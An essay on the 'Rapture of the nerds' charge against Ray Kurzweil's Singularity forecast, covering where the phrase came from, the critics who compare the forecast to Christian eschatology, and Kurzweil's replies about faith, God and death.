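# The "Rapture of the Nerds" charge against Ray Kurzweil's Singularity, and the replies

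## Where the phrase came from

Ray Kurzweil, born in 1948, is an American inventor and writer who became known for machines that read printed text aloud to blind people. He is now best known for two forecasts. He predicts that machines will match human intelligence by 2029, and that by 2045 people will merge with machine intelligence far beyond today's human intelligence, an event he calls the Singularity. He set out the forecast at length in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), along with the hope that technology will let people put off death indefinitely. Critics jokingly call this "the Rapture of the nerds", charging that Kurzweil's Singularity is a religious hope presented as a scientific forecast.

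Many evangelical Protestants believe in the Rapture, when Christ will take the faithful up to heaven in the last days and leave the rest behind. They find the scene in Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians, where the dead in Christ rise and the living join them in the clouds. Like Kurzweil's forecast, the Rapture offers people alive now a chance of never dying, and people like to name the year for both. The Guardian's *God in the Machine* is a memoir by a writer who grew up among pastors who "were always throwing out new dates for the Rapture", and who later carried a book of Kurzweil's everywhere, as if it were "a secret gospel". The memoir describes Kurzweil's promises in Christian terms, including minds "resurrected" on supercomputers, incorruptible bodies and a paradise on Earth. Because a former believer chose these terms, they are poor evidence of how Kurzweil himself writes, but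 they show how readily hope in the Singularity could replace hope in the Rapture.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction novelist, popularised the term "the Singularity" before Kurzweil took it up, notably in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA symposium. He predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end soon after.

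### The line in *The Cassini Division*

Most people who quote the phrase trace it to *The Cassini Division* (1998), a novel by Ken MacLeod, a Scottish science fiction writer who had been a computer programmer and a Trotskyist activist. The novel has "the Rapture for nerds", with "for" rather than "of". Shalizi (1999) quoted it that way in a review, *The True Knowledge vs. the Rapture for Nerds*. SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* has the same words and credits them to "a character" in the novel. Later writers mostly don't mention that a character says the line, and treat it as MacLeod's own opinion.

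The character is apparently the narrator, Ellen May Ngwethu. Jef Poskanzer, a participant in Doctorow, Lebkowsky and Newcomb's *Cory Doctorow and Charlie Stross* (2012), a public discussion on the online forum the WELL, remembered the line as Ellen "mocking the Outwarders". That is one reader's memory, but it fits the voice of the book's opening, reprinted in MacLeod's omnibus *Divisions* (2009). In 2303, Ellen is more than two hundred years old and belongs to the Cassini Division, the military force that guards a socialist solar system against the Outwarders. The Outwarders were once human settlers in space who argued politics with Ellen's side in cramped habitats. Then they turned themselves into something faster and stranger, broke up Jupiter's largest moon and built a wormhole. Most of them disintegrated soon afterwards, but others drifted down into Jupiter's atmosphere and sent out a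 burst of viruses that crashed every computer in the solar system.

Ellen has reasons for her contempt, and she does not hide it. She says the Division existed "to kick post-human ass". When she meets a man who has come back from the dead as a copy of his former self, she regards him not as a human being but as "just a clever copy of one". Kara.Reviews' *The Cassini Division* gives another reason from the plot, which is that the builders of the wormhole copied people's minds by force and put the copies to work on it. When Ellen says "the Rapture for nerds", she is sneering at people who took themselves for gods and wrecked the world as they ascended. The phrase is also a joke about her own position, since she is one of those left behind.

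MacLeod probably wasn't targeting Kurzweil. The novel appeared seven years before *The Singularity Is Near*, when readers who knew the word "Singularity" knew it mainly from Vinge. Ellen gives the Outwarders' history in the opening chapter without mentioning Kurzweil. Kurzweil had published on machine intelligence by 1998, so MacLeod could have had him in mind, but nothing in the record suggests he did. MacLeod was more likely mocking the enthusiasts who were discussing Vinge's idea on mailing lists in the 1990s. Critics, including the science writer John Horgan, later used the phrase against Kurzweil.

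The plot also undercuts the sneer. In *Which Singularity Don't You Want?*, a post to a science fiction newsgroup, Sullivan (2005) pointed out that people who quote the line tend to forget that "the nerds in the book turned out to be *right*". They had their Rapture, and the minds that emerged were conscious, "not zombie programs". Another reader, Peter Tillman, replied that they stayed conscious only until Ellen destroyed them. Sullivan then qualified his point. The Outwarders who built the wormhole had gone mad, and the conscious minds in the story are their "newly sane descendants", so the first generation's attempt at transcendence did fail on its own terms.

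Still, if mind uploading (copying a person's mind from the brain into a computer) yields a real person, Ellen has killed a great many people. Glenn (2020), in *Diamond Age 75 (53)*, takes the novel's central philosophical question to be whether an uploaded mind is a person or "just a sentient virus". Shalizi finished the book unable to say whether its heroine was the saviour of the human race, the biggest mass murderer in history, or both. The line is a poor authority against Kurzweil, because its speaker is a partisan whose judgement about uploaded minds the story later undermines. MacLeod's plot is not an argument for Kurzweil either, since a novel cannot show that uploading would work.

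### Who said it first

The usual story is that MacLeod coined the phrase, and some well-placed people have helped spread it. In a 2007 column for the science fiction magazine Locus, the novelist Cory Doctorow wrote that "Ken MacLeod calls the Singularity 'the rapture of the nerds'". This changed "for" to "of" and turned a character's jibe into the author's opinion. A year later the novelist Charles Stross told the Guardian that MacLeod had "dubbed" it "the rapture of the nerds", in an interview that Canavan (2008) quoted on his blog in *The Rapture of the Nerds*. A participant in the WELL discussion quoted a New York Times article with the same attribution and the same "of". Pawel Frelik, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, restored the correct wording but repeated that MacLeod had used it first. He also called MacLeod's use "clearly dismissive and ironic", which is a fair description of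 the narrator's attitude but perhaps less so of the book's. A third variant, "the Rapture of the geeks", has no clear origin but also circulates.

Stross corrected the story in the WELL discussion in September 2012. He wrote that he had forgotten where the phrase first came from, but that MacLeod said he had "acquired" it elsewhere. Stross promised to ask him again when they next met, and warned that this would probably be in a pub and that he might not remember the answer. His account is second-hand and vague, but it deserves more weight than the earlier attributions, including his own, because he knew MacLeod socially and was reporting what MacLeod had told him. Biographical accounts of MacLeod also say that he denies coining the phrase, and cite an essay he wrote for the magazine Aeon about communism and the ideal of global humanity.

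Neither account identifies the person MacLeod got the phrase from, and no earlier text with the exact words has turned up. But a good deal of similar talk survives from before 1998, much of it on the mailing list of the Extropians, an early group of transhumanists, who hold that humanity should use technology to overcome biological limits, including ageing and death. In December 1996 the list had a thread called "Singularity-worship". One of the keenest advocates of the Singularity was Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a teenager and later a prominent writer on the dangers of AI. In Yudkowsky (1996), *Re: Singularity-worship*, he insisted that his views came from his own experience of unusual intelligence and "not from the tradition of the Apocalypse". He probably wrote this because someone had suggested that they did come from that tradition, or because he expected someone to.

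The following August, Yudkowsky returned to the thread in *Sandberg 1, Yudkowsky 0* (Yudkowsky, 1997). He quoted a warning that he believed came from Anders Sandberg, a Swedish transhumanist, that the concept had "all the earmarks of an idea that can lead to cultishness, and passivity". Yudkowsky had found it incredible that anyone could read about the Singularity and then sit back and wait for it. He conceded the point after a professor who had read and liked his essay on the subject said he might retire. Sandberg's worry was practical, and it differs from the one in MacLeod's joke. Someone who expects salvation on a fixed date may stop working on anything else, whether or not the date is right.

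The Rapture itself appeared a month later, on 24 September 1997, when a member posting as The Low Golden Willow (1997) wrote that "the Rapturists here" had asked for ideas on how to spread the message. The writer advised against it, arguing that most people would find the message horrifying, but spoke of "our ideas", so this was teasing within the group. Transhuman Page's *The Singularity* quotes a still closer parallel from a mock dictionary called "Godling's Glossary", which defines the Singularity as "The Techno-Rapture", a black hole in the Extropian worldview that keeps anyone from knowing what lies on the far side. The page is undated, so the entry may have been written before or after MacLeod's novel. Sullivan was still using "Technorapture" in 2005 for the most extreme version of the idea, in which everyone on Earth uploads within hours and perhaps vanishes from the physical universe.

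This limited evidence does not show who first put "Rapture" and "nerds" together, but it makes it likely that MacLeod picked up a joke already circulating among transhumanists and science fiction readers in their circles. If so, the comparison with religion began among people who took the Singularity seriously and worried about how some of their friends approached it.

### The comic novel of 2012

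The most prominent use of the "of" version is as the title of a novel by Doctorow and Stross, which Kirkus Reviews lists for release on 18 September 2012. The full text is free to download from Doctorow's website. Its hero is Huw Jones, a bad-tempered Welsh potter who distrusts any technology more advanced than a bicycle. Most of humanity, including his parents, has uploaded itself into a cloud of computers built from dismantled moons and planets, and about a billion people remain on Earth. The uploaded keep sending them inventions that nobody asked for. According to Publishers Weekly, Huw is called for jury service to decide which of these inventions are worth having and which are too dangerous to touch. In Libya he catches an infection that turns him into a communications device for an alien ambassador, because a lifetime of speaking Welsh has made his throat suitable. His pursuers chase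 him to North America, where he becomes a woman, and he eventually enters the cloud and testifies before a galactic court that is considering whether to exterminate everyone who still has a body.

The satire has several targets. The uploaded are bored meddlers with godlike powers who behave like spammers, while Huw, the man who stayed behind, is a crank. Actual Christians are mocked too, with the United States reduced to a backwater called the Sovereign Christian States of America. Frelik also found jokes about corporate mergers and people who volunteer to edit online reference works. He enjoyed the book but thought there was little in it besides the jokes. It doesn't offer a sustained argument that the Singularity is a religion.

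Neither Doctorow nor Stross held that view without qualification. Doctorow, who had interviewed Kurzweil in 2005, came closest to it in his Locus column, where he described the Singularity as an apocalypse for believers in progress, one that "ends the human race in rapture and joy", and called MacLeod's phrase apt. Yet on the WELL in 2012 he said that the novel reflected "a kind of measured ambivalence, rather than raw contempt", and that parts of the Singularity story excited him as much as they did its most ardent promoters. In 2008 Stross complained about the Singularity's use in fiction, saying that too many writers had misunderstood Vinge's idea and used it as "magic pixie dust that could do anything". If the Singularity happened tomorrow and everyone uploaded to "AI heaven", he thought "it'd be kind of cool". He added, "I'm a skeptic, not a hater. But I wouldn't call myself an optimist,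 either."

Jon Lebkowsky, one of the people questioning the two novelists, expressed the firmest disbelief in that conversation. He could not imagine how anyone might upload a human consciousness, since even a faithful copy would leave the original person behind. In reply, Stross recommended *Mind Children*, by the roboticist Hans Moravec, which he said contained a plausible thought experiment on how uploading might work.

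## The case that Kurzweil's Singularity is a religious vision

Critics who call the Singularity a Rapture usually mean that the idea matches Christian beliefs about the end of the world, that people believe in it because they are afraid of dying, and that the science doesn't support it, so belief in it must rest partly on faith. These three claims need different evidence, and a reader can accept any one without the others.

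### The same ending

In *The Singularity and the Rapture*, the theologian Cole-Turner (2012) compared Kurzweil's forecast with a popular version of Christian eschatology, the doctrine about the end of history and the final fate of humanity. He compared *The Singularity Is Near* with *The Late Great Planet Earth* (1970), in which the evangelical writer Hal Lindsey and his co-author Carole Carlson described the last days as a series of events. The table draws on Cole-Turner's article and on *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* by Geraci (2010), a scholar of religion. Both articles appeared in the journal Zygon.

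| | Lindsey | Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Within about forty years of the founding of Israel in 1948 | Machines match human intelligence by 2029; the Singularity comes in 2045 |
| The body | Believers receive a new body that doesn't age, hurt or decay | People merge with machines, and in a virtual world a virtual body will do |
| Death | Believers alive at the Rapture escape it | Minds live on as software |
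| The dead | They rise when Christ returns | Powerful computers recreate them as near-perfect copies |
| The universe | Christ takes apart the atoms of the galaxy and makes a new heaven and earth | Intelligence spreads until it fills all matter |
| The cause | God | Human technology, then the superhuman intelligence it creates |

Cole-Turner found that both men expect the changes to come within a generation, in distinct stages that they think people can know in advance. The return of the dead is probably the most telling likeness, because few secular forecasters expect it, though many expect longer lives and cleverer machines. Kurzweil hopes to recreate his father, a conductor who fled Austria in 1938 and used to discuss music and computers with him, according to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), the chapter on Kurzweil in Adam Becker's book *More Everything Forever*.

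Lindsey's and Kurzweil's visions are less alike in other respects. In Lindsey's, people can do little except decide whether to believe, while in Kurzweil's they build the technology that saves them, although Cole-Turner adds that their part shrinks once superhuman intelligence takes over. Kurzweil's forecast also has no counterpart to Lindsey's Satan, Antichrist or last judgement. Escape from the body is less Christian than critics tend to assume. Christian doctrine promises the dead new bodies, and Cole-Turner notes that most biblical scholars think the idea of a person living on without a body is foreign to the Bible. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books found the idea that a mortal body holds a spark of consciousness in some versions of Christianity, but also in Platonism and among the Gnostics, who believed souls were condemned to live in a dark material world.

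"Transcension", rather than uploading, was the part of Kurzweil's book that reminded Cole-Turner of the Rapture itself. In this speculation, which Kurzweil took from the futurist John Smart, a civilisation fills its region of space with intelligence, creates a new universe and leaves this one.

None of this shows where Kurzweil's ideas came from. Everyone dies, so people with no contact with each other might well come to hope to escape death in the same way. Geraci makes the stronger claim that belief in uploading and transcendent machines is "the result of pervasive Judaeo-Christian apocalyptic beliefs". He calls the genre "Apocalyptic AI" and treats the popular books of Kurzweil and Moravec as its main texts.

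Much of his argument also rests on resemblances, though deeper ones. Ancient Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writers thought that good people suffered in a corrupt world, that God would soon replace it with a pure one, and that he had settled this in advance. For Moravec and Kurzweil, the body holds the mind back, and evolution will soon free it. Kurzweil's guarantee of this is the law of accelerating returns, his thesis that information technologies improve exponentially because each advance speeds the next.

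Geraci's better evidence comes from Japan. If Western ideas about robots owe something to Western religion, a country with different religions ought to have different ideas, and he argues that Japan does. Followers of Shinto find sacred power in rocks, rivers and manufactured things. When Japanese factories first installed robots, Shinto priests often performed rituals and workers brought flowers. The roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the potential for buddhahood. In this setting a robot is a companion in the world rather than a means of leaving it.

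This is the right sort of comparison, but it covers only two cultures, which differ in much besides religion. Geraci admits that the work on Japan needs "considerably more data", and that nobody could have predicted from studying ancient Christianity that people would want to upload their minds into robots. He also doesn't trace what Moravec or Kurzweil read or were taught, which would be the most direct evidence of Christian influence. So he makes that influence plausible without establishing it. Nor does he claim that it refutes their predictions, since he thinks the religious content matters whether or not they are accurate.

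### Dates and lifetimes

The evidence that fear of death drives the forecast begins with a 1993 talk in Austria, "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea", by Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab. She listed everyone she could find who had publicly predicted that people would download their minds into computers, and plotted each predicted date against the year the predictor would turn seventy. According to her colleague Rodney Brooks, the years matched in every case, but the data no longer exist.

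Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of Wired magazine, took up the idea in 2007 in *The Maes-Garreau Point*, on his blog The Technium. He named the point partly after Joel Garreau, a journalist who had noticed the same hope. Kelly proposed a law that most favourable predictions about future technology will come true, if they do, just in time for the person who made them. Maes had not kept her data, so he gathered predictions of the Singularity himself. He found that only half of the dates fell within the predictor's lifetime, even though he assumed that everyone would live to be a hundred. Kelly also suggested an innocent explanation, which is that people find it hard to imagine the world after their own death and so place their forecasts before it.

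Others have since tested the idea on larger collections of forecasts. In a passage of *How We're Predicting AI* headed "Nerds Don't Get Raptured", Armstrong and Sotala (2012) examined 55 predictions of human-level AI for which they could estimate how long the predictor would live. Only 12 (22%) fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports a related test on a later version of the same data. If people dated AI to the end of their own lives, older people would expect a shorter wait, so age and predicted waiting time would have a strong negative correlation. The correlation was -0.017, which is close to zero.

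These results count against the claim that predictions cluster just before death, but not against Kelly's looser version, in which the date only has to fall sometime before death. A thirty-year-old who forecasts anything for the next half-century will probably satisfy that version. AI Impacts adds a better reason for caution, noting that human-level AI would not in itself save anyone from dying, whereas uploading and the Singularity might, so wishful thinking could still affect forecasts of those.

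Kurzweil's dates fit Kelly's measure but not Maes's. He turned seventy in 2018, well before 2029 and 2045, but he will not turn a hundred until 2048, three years after his date for the Singularity. His conduct is more revealing than his dates. He follows an anti-ageing regimen in order to "live long enough to live forever", and with the physician Terry Grossman he founded a company that sells longevity supplements. Few people would deny that he very much wants not to die. But Horgan, his most persistent critic, wants the same thing. Horgan opened his main article on the subject by describing his grey hair and bad knee, and wrote that he would love to believe the Singularity was near, but that wish didn't make him believe it.

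### Horgan and the neural code

That article, Horgan's *The Consciousness Conundrum*, appeared in June 2008 in a special issue of the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. The editor titled his introduction *Waiting for the Rapture* and in it described the Singularity idea "in all its loopy glory".

Horgan started from a calculation popular among Singularitarians, people who expect the Singularity and shape their lives or work around it. The brain has about a quadrillion synapses, the junctions between its cells. If each one handles ten electrical pulses, or "spikes", a second, the brain performs ten quadrillion operations a second. Horgan accepted the Singularitarians' prediction that computers would soon be faster. Eight years later, in an updated version in Scientific American, *The Singularity and the Neural Code*, he noted that some supercomputers had already passed that speed.

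His objection is that speed is not enough. Anyone who wants to upload a mind, or to transfer the brain's tricks to a machine, must first know the neural code, the rules by which activity in brain cells produces perception, memory and thought. He then goes through the candidates:

- **A rate code.** In the 1930s Edgar Adrian showed that sensory cells fire faster when the stimulus is stronger. Horgan compares this to communicating only by humming at different pitches.
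- **A temporal code.** The timing of the spikes may matter as well as their number. The sequences 010101 and 100011 each contain three spikes, so a rate code treats them as the same message, while a temporal code treats them as different ones.
- **A population code.** The message may lie in many cells firing together. In 1990 Francis Crick and Christof Koch proposed that cells firing in step, forty times a second, play a key part in consciousness.
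- **Single cells.** Koch and the neurosurgeon Itzhak Fried found cells in epileptic patients that responded to pictures of particular people, such as Bill Clinton.

Neuroscientists had not agreed on any of these. Koch told Horgan that there might be no universal principle, because brains keep "inventing new codes as necessary".

Horgan then turns from brains in general to individual people, using a thought experiment by the neurobiologist Steven Rose. Rose imagines a "cerebroscope" that records everything in his brain as he watches a red bus come down the street. Even with a perfect recording, scientists could not tell what he was feeling, because his response depends on his whole past, including a day in childhood when a bus almost ran him over. Horgan concludes that no one could extract a mind from a brain and transfer it to another medium. "Let's face it," he writes. "The singularity is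 a religious rather than a scientific vision." He then quotes MacLeod's phrase "the rapture for nerds" and tells engineers to work on poverty, disease and climate change instead.

Horgan had good support for his view of the state of neuroscience. Eric Kandel, who won a Nobel Prize for work on memory, told him that "no one has the foggiest notion" how a brain makes a mind. Horgan's argument from there against uploading is weaker. Rose's story shows how hard it would be to read a mind, but copying one is a different task. If someone reproduced a brain in enough detail, the copy would include the effects of the childhood incident, whether or not anybody could interpret them. Armstrong and Sotala thought brain emulation was one of the few routes to AI whose advocates had argued convincingly that it needed only hard work, with no new insight. Rose's point that the brain also processes information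 through its genes and hormones is harder to answer, because a copy of the spikes and connections alone might leave out something essential.

Neuroscientists' ignorance of the neural code in 2008 also doesn't show that they will never crack it. When Horgan asked Koch in an interview, *Christof Koch on Free Will*, whether scientists would ever crack the code and whether that could lead to mind-reading, Koch answered, "Of course." Thinking as Hobby's *IEEE on The Singularity* (2008), a blog review published the same week as the 2008 article, pointed out that neuroscientists already understood one temporal code fairly well. A barn owl locates a sound from the tiny difference in when cells on each side of its head fire.

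Horgan's argument does little to weaken the forecast for 2029, because engineers may not need the neural code to build an intelligent machine. As evidence of how little AI had achieved, he quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who had said that computers could not even tell cats from dogs. Computers now do this easily because they were trained on huge numbers of examples, and no one had to crack the neural code first.

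Horgan's last step, from "unscientific" to "religious", needs a premise that he leaves out. Bringsjord and his co-authors (2011) supplied something like it. They argued that a belief deserves to be taken seriously if it rests on observation or rigorous argument, and that belief in the Singularity rests on neither, so at best it is "a religious view of the lowest order". Their observation was that a sharp toddler used language far better than any machine. Language models have since reversed that evidence, which by the paper's own standard should count in the forecast's favour. The premise is also doubtful, because a forecast can go beyond its evidence without being religious, as when a company badly overestimates next year's sales. To show that Kurzweil's error, if it is one, is religious, a critic has to go back to what he promises and why he wants it.

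### Genomes, cures and jeers

Horgan extended the attack to medicine in *Science Cult* (2009), written for Newsweek. He accused Kurzweil of "excessive faith" in biotechnology and listed its disappointments. Hundreds of gene therapy trials had not produced one unqualified success, and the United States had spent more than $70 billion on cancer research since 1971 without much improvement in treatment. The best neural implant, the artificial cochlea, had restored hearing to more than 100,000 people, but artificial retinas gave most users only flashes of light. He ended by calling the Singularity "an apocalyptic cult masquerading as science". Doctors now have approved gene therapies, so that part of his list is out of date, and it was always better evidence against Kurzweil's timetable than against the possibility of slowing ageing.

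The most specific dispute is in *Singularity Schtick*, published by Scientific American in 2010. Kurzweil had written that the brain "is at least 100 million times simpler than it appears", because its design is in the genome, which compresses to about 50 million bytes. He was presumably comparing the size of the genome with the number of connections in the brain, since multiplying the two figures gives five quadrillion, which is close to that number.

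Horgan replied that neuroscientists and geneticists had spent two decades finding more and more complexity, and he cited the meagre medical benefits of the Human Genome Project. That is a fair reason to doubt that the work will be quick, but it doesn't answer an argument about information. A better answer is that a short set of instructions can be very hard to understand. The genome works only inside living cells, which build a brain over years of growth and experience. It contains no plan of the brain, and its size in bytes doesn't measure how hard it is to predict what the cells will do.

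Much of the rest of the piece is mockery. Horgan calls the Singularity the "rapture of the geeks" and describes a 2008 conference where he had debated Kurzweil as "a revival meeting for the faithful". He makes one sound point, that clever admirers don't make a belief credible, since he also knows clever Catholics and Buddhists. He also wonders whether Kurzweil still believes any of it or is just selling books and supplements. This undercuts his main charge, because Kurzweil can't be acting on faith if he doesn't believe what he is selling.

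### From Kurzweil to the AI industry

For years critics could point to the slow progress of AI. Popular Science's *The End Is A.I* called the Singularity "the rapture for nerds" because more than sixty years of research had still not produced smart machines. Few critics could argue that way now, and recent versions of the charge rely much more on the vision's content and the motives behind it. They also extend beyond Kurzweil. Becker's *More Everything Forever* has a chapter on him, but Farrell (2025) notes in a review, *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, that the book begins with Yudkowsky, whose ambitions for humanity include perfect health and immortality.

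Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race* (2026) quotes two critics who apply the religious comparison to the whole AI industry. Torres, a critic of transhumanism and related movements, likens the Singularity to the Rapture, fears of an AI apocalypse to the last judgement, and the freezing of bodies for later revival to resurrection. Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard, considers the belief more influential than most of the world's religions. In November, Kahn (2026), in *Technofuturism is an Apocalyptic Religion That Wants to Kill Us All*, interpreted Elon Musk's prediction that money won't matter in 2036 more as a preacher's vision of the world to come than as economics.

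In September 2026, nineteen years after he proposed his law, Kelly told the political writer Nils Gilman, "There is something to 'the rapture of the nerds.'" Gilman reported the conversation in *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition* (2026). Kelly thought it silly that people expect AI either to bring heaven on earth or to kill everyone, and imagine nothing in between. Kelly, who is religious himself, expects slow, uneven improvement that keeps creating new problems.

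Gilman was writing in the week that a researcher at the AI company Anthropic resigned and publicly warned that the industry was gambling with people's lives. He goes further, treating such fears and the hope of paradise as one faith, held by a small group of initiates who think they are about to deliver the last judgement. He borrows the idea from the political philosopher Eric Voegelin, who said much the same of Marxism and fascism.

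Extending the charge to pessimists weakens it, because a wish to live forever might explain why someone expects to be uploaded in 2045 but cannot explain why someone expects to be killed by 2030. The more people the label covers, the less informative it is. According to TIME's *Why Silicon Valley's Vision of the AI Future Should Worry You* (2026), everyone has an eschatology of some kind, and political optimism is one. If that is right, both Kurzweil and his critics have one.

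## Kurzweil's replies, and what he says about God and death

Kurzweil was answering comparisons between his ideas and religion years before Horgan wrote about him. No reply from him to the phrase "the Rapture of the nerds" has turned up, but he has responded to people who made much the same point. He concedes more than most of his critics notice. He has written that humanity needs a new religion, and that this religion will one day have something like a God. But he denies that he takes the forecast on faith.

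### The reply to Lanier

In 2000 the virtual reality pioneer Jaron Lanier published *One Half a Manifesto*, an attack on "cybernetic totalism", his term for roughly the belief that information processing is the best way to understand everything, including people. Lanier described the future its believers expected as "an eschatological cataclysm". He also complained that they were relying on a "Deus ex Machina", the god who resolves the plot at the end of a play, to supply software as good as their hardware. Kurzweil (2001) answered both complaints in *One Half of an Argument*, on the website Edge.

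His plan for the software, he wrote, was to reverse-engineer the brain one region at a time. The researcher Lloyd Watts had already modelled more than a dozen of the regions that process sound, and speech recognition software using his models could pick out one speaker against background noise. That doesn't show that scientists would model the whole brain within thirty years, as Kurzweil expected, but people can check the progress of a research programme, which they can't do with a miracle. As for the cataclysm, he saw the Singularity as a continuation of evolution, "neither utopian nor dystopian", that would bring new dangers as well as relief from poverty and suffering.

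Elsewhere in the essay, though, Kurzweil used religious language himself. He argued that scientists can measure the brain activity and behaviour that go with an experience, but not the experience itself, and that any consciousness detector would have philosophical assumptions built in. Yet a world with nobody to experience it, he wrote, "may as well not exist". He concluded that there is "a critical role for philosophy, which we sometimes call religion". When he reused the sentence in his 2005 book, he dropped the last five words, perhaps because he had reconsidered them or perhaps only to shorten it. Either way, he was using "religion" to mean serious thought about questions that measurement can't settle, which doesn't require believing anything on faith.

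He had used the word "spiritual" just as freely. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) equates being spiritual with being conscious, and predicts that machines will go to "real and virtual houses of worship" to meditate and pray. *Ray Kurzweil and the Postsecularization Hypothesis* (Cannon, 2014) collects many such passages. Cannon, a Mormon transhumanist who approves of them, argues that Kurzweil chose this language deliberately and became widely known as a thinker only after he did so. The timing alone is weak evidence that the language helped make him known, because his forecasts were also becoming more dramatic in those years.

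### Faith and understanding

Kurzweil's fullest answer is in *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005), published three years before Horgan's article in IEEE Spectrum. George Gilder, a writer on technology and economics, had called Kurzweil's views "a substitute vision" for people who had lost their religious faith. Kurzweil found this understandable, because there were "at least apparent similarities" between expecting the Singularity and expecting the transformations that religions describe. But he wrote that he had not been looking for an alternative to faith. He had started studying trends in technology to time his inventions and decide when to launch companies. This work grew into a theory of how technology evolves, which led him to think about society and his own life. He came to the questions that religions address, such as mortality and the purpose of life, only after that. He concluded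 that being a Singularitarian "is not a matter of faith but one of understanding".

If this history is accurate, it answers the suspicion that Kurzweil began with a wish for salvation and then looked for graphs to support it. The evidence for it is his own word. He says he began studying the acceleration of technology in the 1970s, and his father died in 1970, so the dates fit his account but would also fit if grief had motivated him. Even if he did begin with practical research, he could still have stopped looking hard for its weak points once it seemed to offer a way out of death.

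The book's prologue has some of the evidence Geraci lacked about what Kurzweil read and learned as a child. His parents, both artists, had fled the Holocaust, and they sent him to a Unitarian church. His class spent six months on each religion, going to its services and reading its books. His grandfather, who had once handled manuscripts by Leonardo da Vinci, spoke of the experience as if he had touched the work of God. Kurzweil writes that the religion of his childhood was "veneration for human creativity and the power of ideas". He also loved the Tom Swift Jr. adventure novels, in which a young inventor saves everyone by having the right idea. The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right—Sort Of* points to another influence, Arthur C. Clarke's *Profiles of the Future*, which Kurzweil still quotes in his lectures.

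This upbringing had little in common with Hal Lindsey's teaching about the last days, although Kurzweil probably met apocalyptic ideas as a boy while studying the world's religions in turn. It made him an optimist. He remains convinced that people can find an idea to solve every problem, from ill health to difficult relationships. This conviction is the part of his outlook closest to faith, because no graph of computing power could show that it is true.

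The same difficulty arises in "Ich bin ein Singularitarian", the chapter where he answers Gilder. Kurzweil writes that the world doesn't need another dogma or cult, then lists fifteen reflections that he calls his personal philosophy. Several are forecasts, which evidence could support or undermine. But he also writes that the purpose of both life and the universe is to create and appreciate ever greater knowledge. He may be right, but he didn't learn this from studying technology trends, so his claim to rely on understanding rather than faith applies to only some of his beliefs.

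Kurzweil addresses the worry about passivity that Yudkowsky had attributed to Anders Sandberg in 1997. The philosopher Max More had raised it too, and Kurzweil agreed with him, arguing that even small delays in new treatments condemn many people to suffer and die. But he also thought two world wars had not made "the slightest dent" in the pace of technology. On that view, people can do little about when the Singularity arrives, but they can still affect how many live to see it.

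### A God who does not exist yet

The most quoted passage on religion in the 2005 book is a dialogue with Bill Gates. Gates gave permission for it, but the book also includes imagined conversations with Charles Darwin and a woman from the year 2104, so this one may not be a transcript. Gates says that Kurzweil's ideas are grounded in science, "but your optimism is almost a religious faith". Kurzweil replies, "Yes, well, we need a new religion." He says religion's main role has been to "rationalize death", since until now people could do little else about it. His new religion would take respect for consciousness from the old ones, and the importance of knowledge from the arts and sciences. It would have no charismatic leader, though he jokes that it might have a charismatic operating system.

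Gates asks whether there is a God in this religion. "Not yet, but there will be," Kurzweil says. He predicts that the universe will wake up once intelligence has saturated its matter and energy, and says that this is "about as close to God as I can imagine". The tone is playful, and he plainly isn't founding a church. But Gates has put the charge to him in a mild form, and Kurzweil doesn't dispute it. He goes on to discuss what a good religion would contain.

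Kurzweil is more careful in a second dialogue, with an imaginary woman called Molly. She asks whether he believes in God, and he answers that he believes the universe exists. He calls this "my personal leap of faith", because he can be sure only of his own thoughts. He also expects the universe to wake up, and he calls this "an informed understanding" more than a belief, because he thinks it rests on the science from which people learn that the universe exists.

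That greatly overstates the science. Astronomers observe galaxies, but nobody has observed a universe becoming conscious. Earlier in the book Kurzweil calculates that intelligence could fill the universe before the end of the twenty-second century, but only if it can get round the speed of light. Otherwise, filling it would take billions of years. He says he would bet on getting round it, but admits this is speculation. He also insists that no objective test can establish whether anything is conscious, so by his own argument no such test could confirm that the universe had woken up.

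Kurzweil ties this God to evolution, which he thinks moves towards greater knowledge, beauty, creativity and love. Monotheists ascribe the same qualities to God without limit. Exponential growth never becomes infinite, so evolution, he writes, "moves inexorably toward this conception of God, although never quite reaching this ideal". His 2001 reply to Lanier has an early version of the passage without the word "inexorably", and there he immediately added that no particular story of the twenty-first century was inevitable. The 2005 wording sounds much more like providence. The claim is also poorly supported, because cheaper computing is not evidence of growing love. Many biologists reject even the narrower claim that biological evolution speeds up exponentially, according to Scientific American's *The Immortal Ambitions of Ray Kurzweil*, a review of a documentary about him.

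At least one religious critic, the philosopher and mathematician William Dembski, complained that Kurzweil was not religious enough. He argued that a machine would stop being a machine if God acted on it, so a "spiritual machine" could be aware only of itself, which he called "an impoverished view of spirituality". Kurzweil replied that Dembski had simply assumed that God communes only with biological humans. The reply is fair, but Dembski had noticed a real difference. The God of the Rapture comes to rescue the faithful, which Kurzweil's God can't do because people and their machines have yet to produce it.

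### Death, backups and copies

Kurzweil regards death as a tragedy because he sees a person as a pattern of knowledge that is lost at death. He considers traditional religion largely "deathist rationalization", an attempt to console people by making the tragedy look like a good thing. He thinks technology will offer a cure for death.

Kurzweil expects the cure to come in stages. Following the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas, he writes that preventing half of a list of medically preventable conditions would raise life expectancy to over 150 years, preventing 90% would raise it to over 500, and preventing 99% to over 1,000. Later, people would back up their minds as software. He adds that most of his own generation, the baby boomers, won't live to benefit because they don't know that they could already slow their ageing. This is probably the closest he comes to the Rapture, since only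 the people who hear the message in time and act on it are saved. But the reason he gives for others missing out is medical, and he expects the technologies to become almost free, as mobile phones did, so he doesn't want to keep anyone out.

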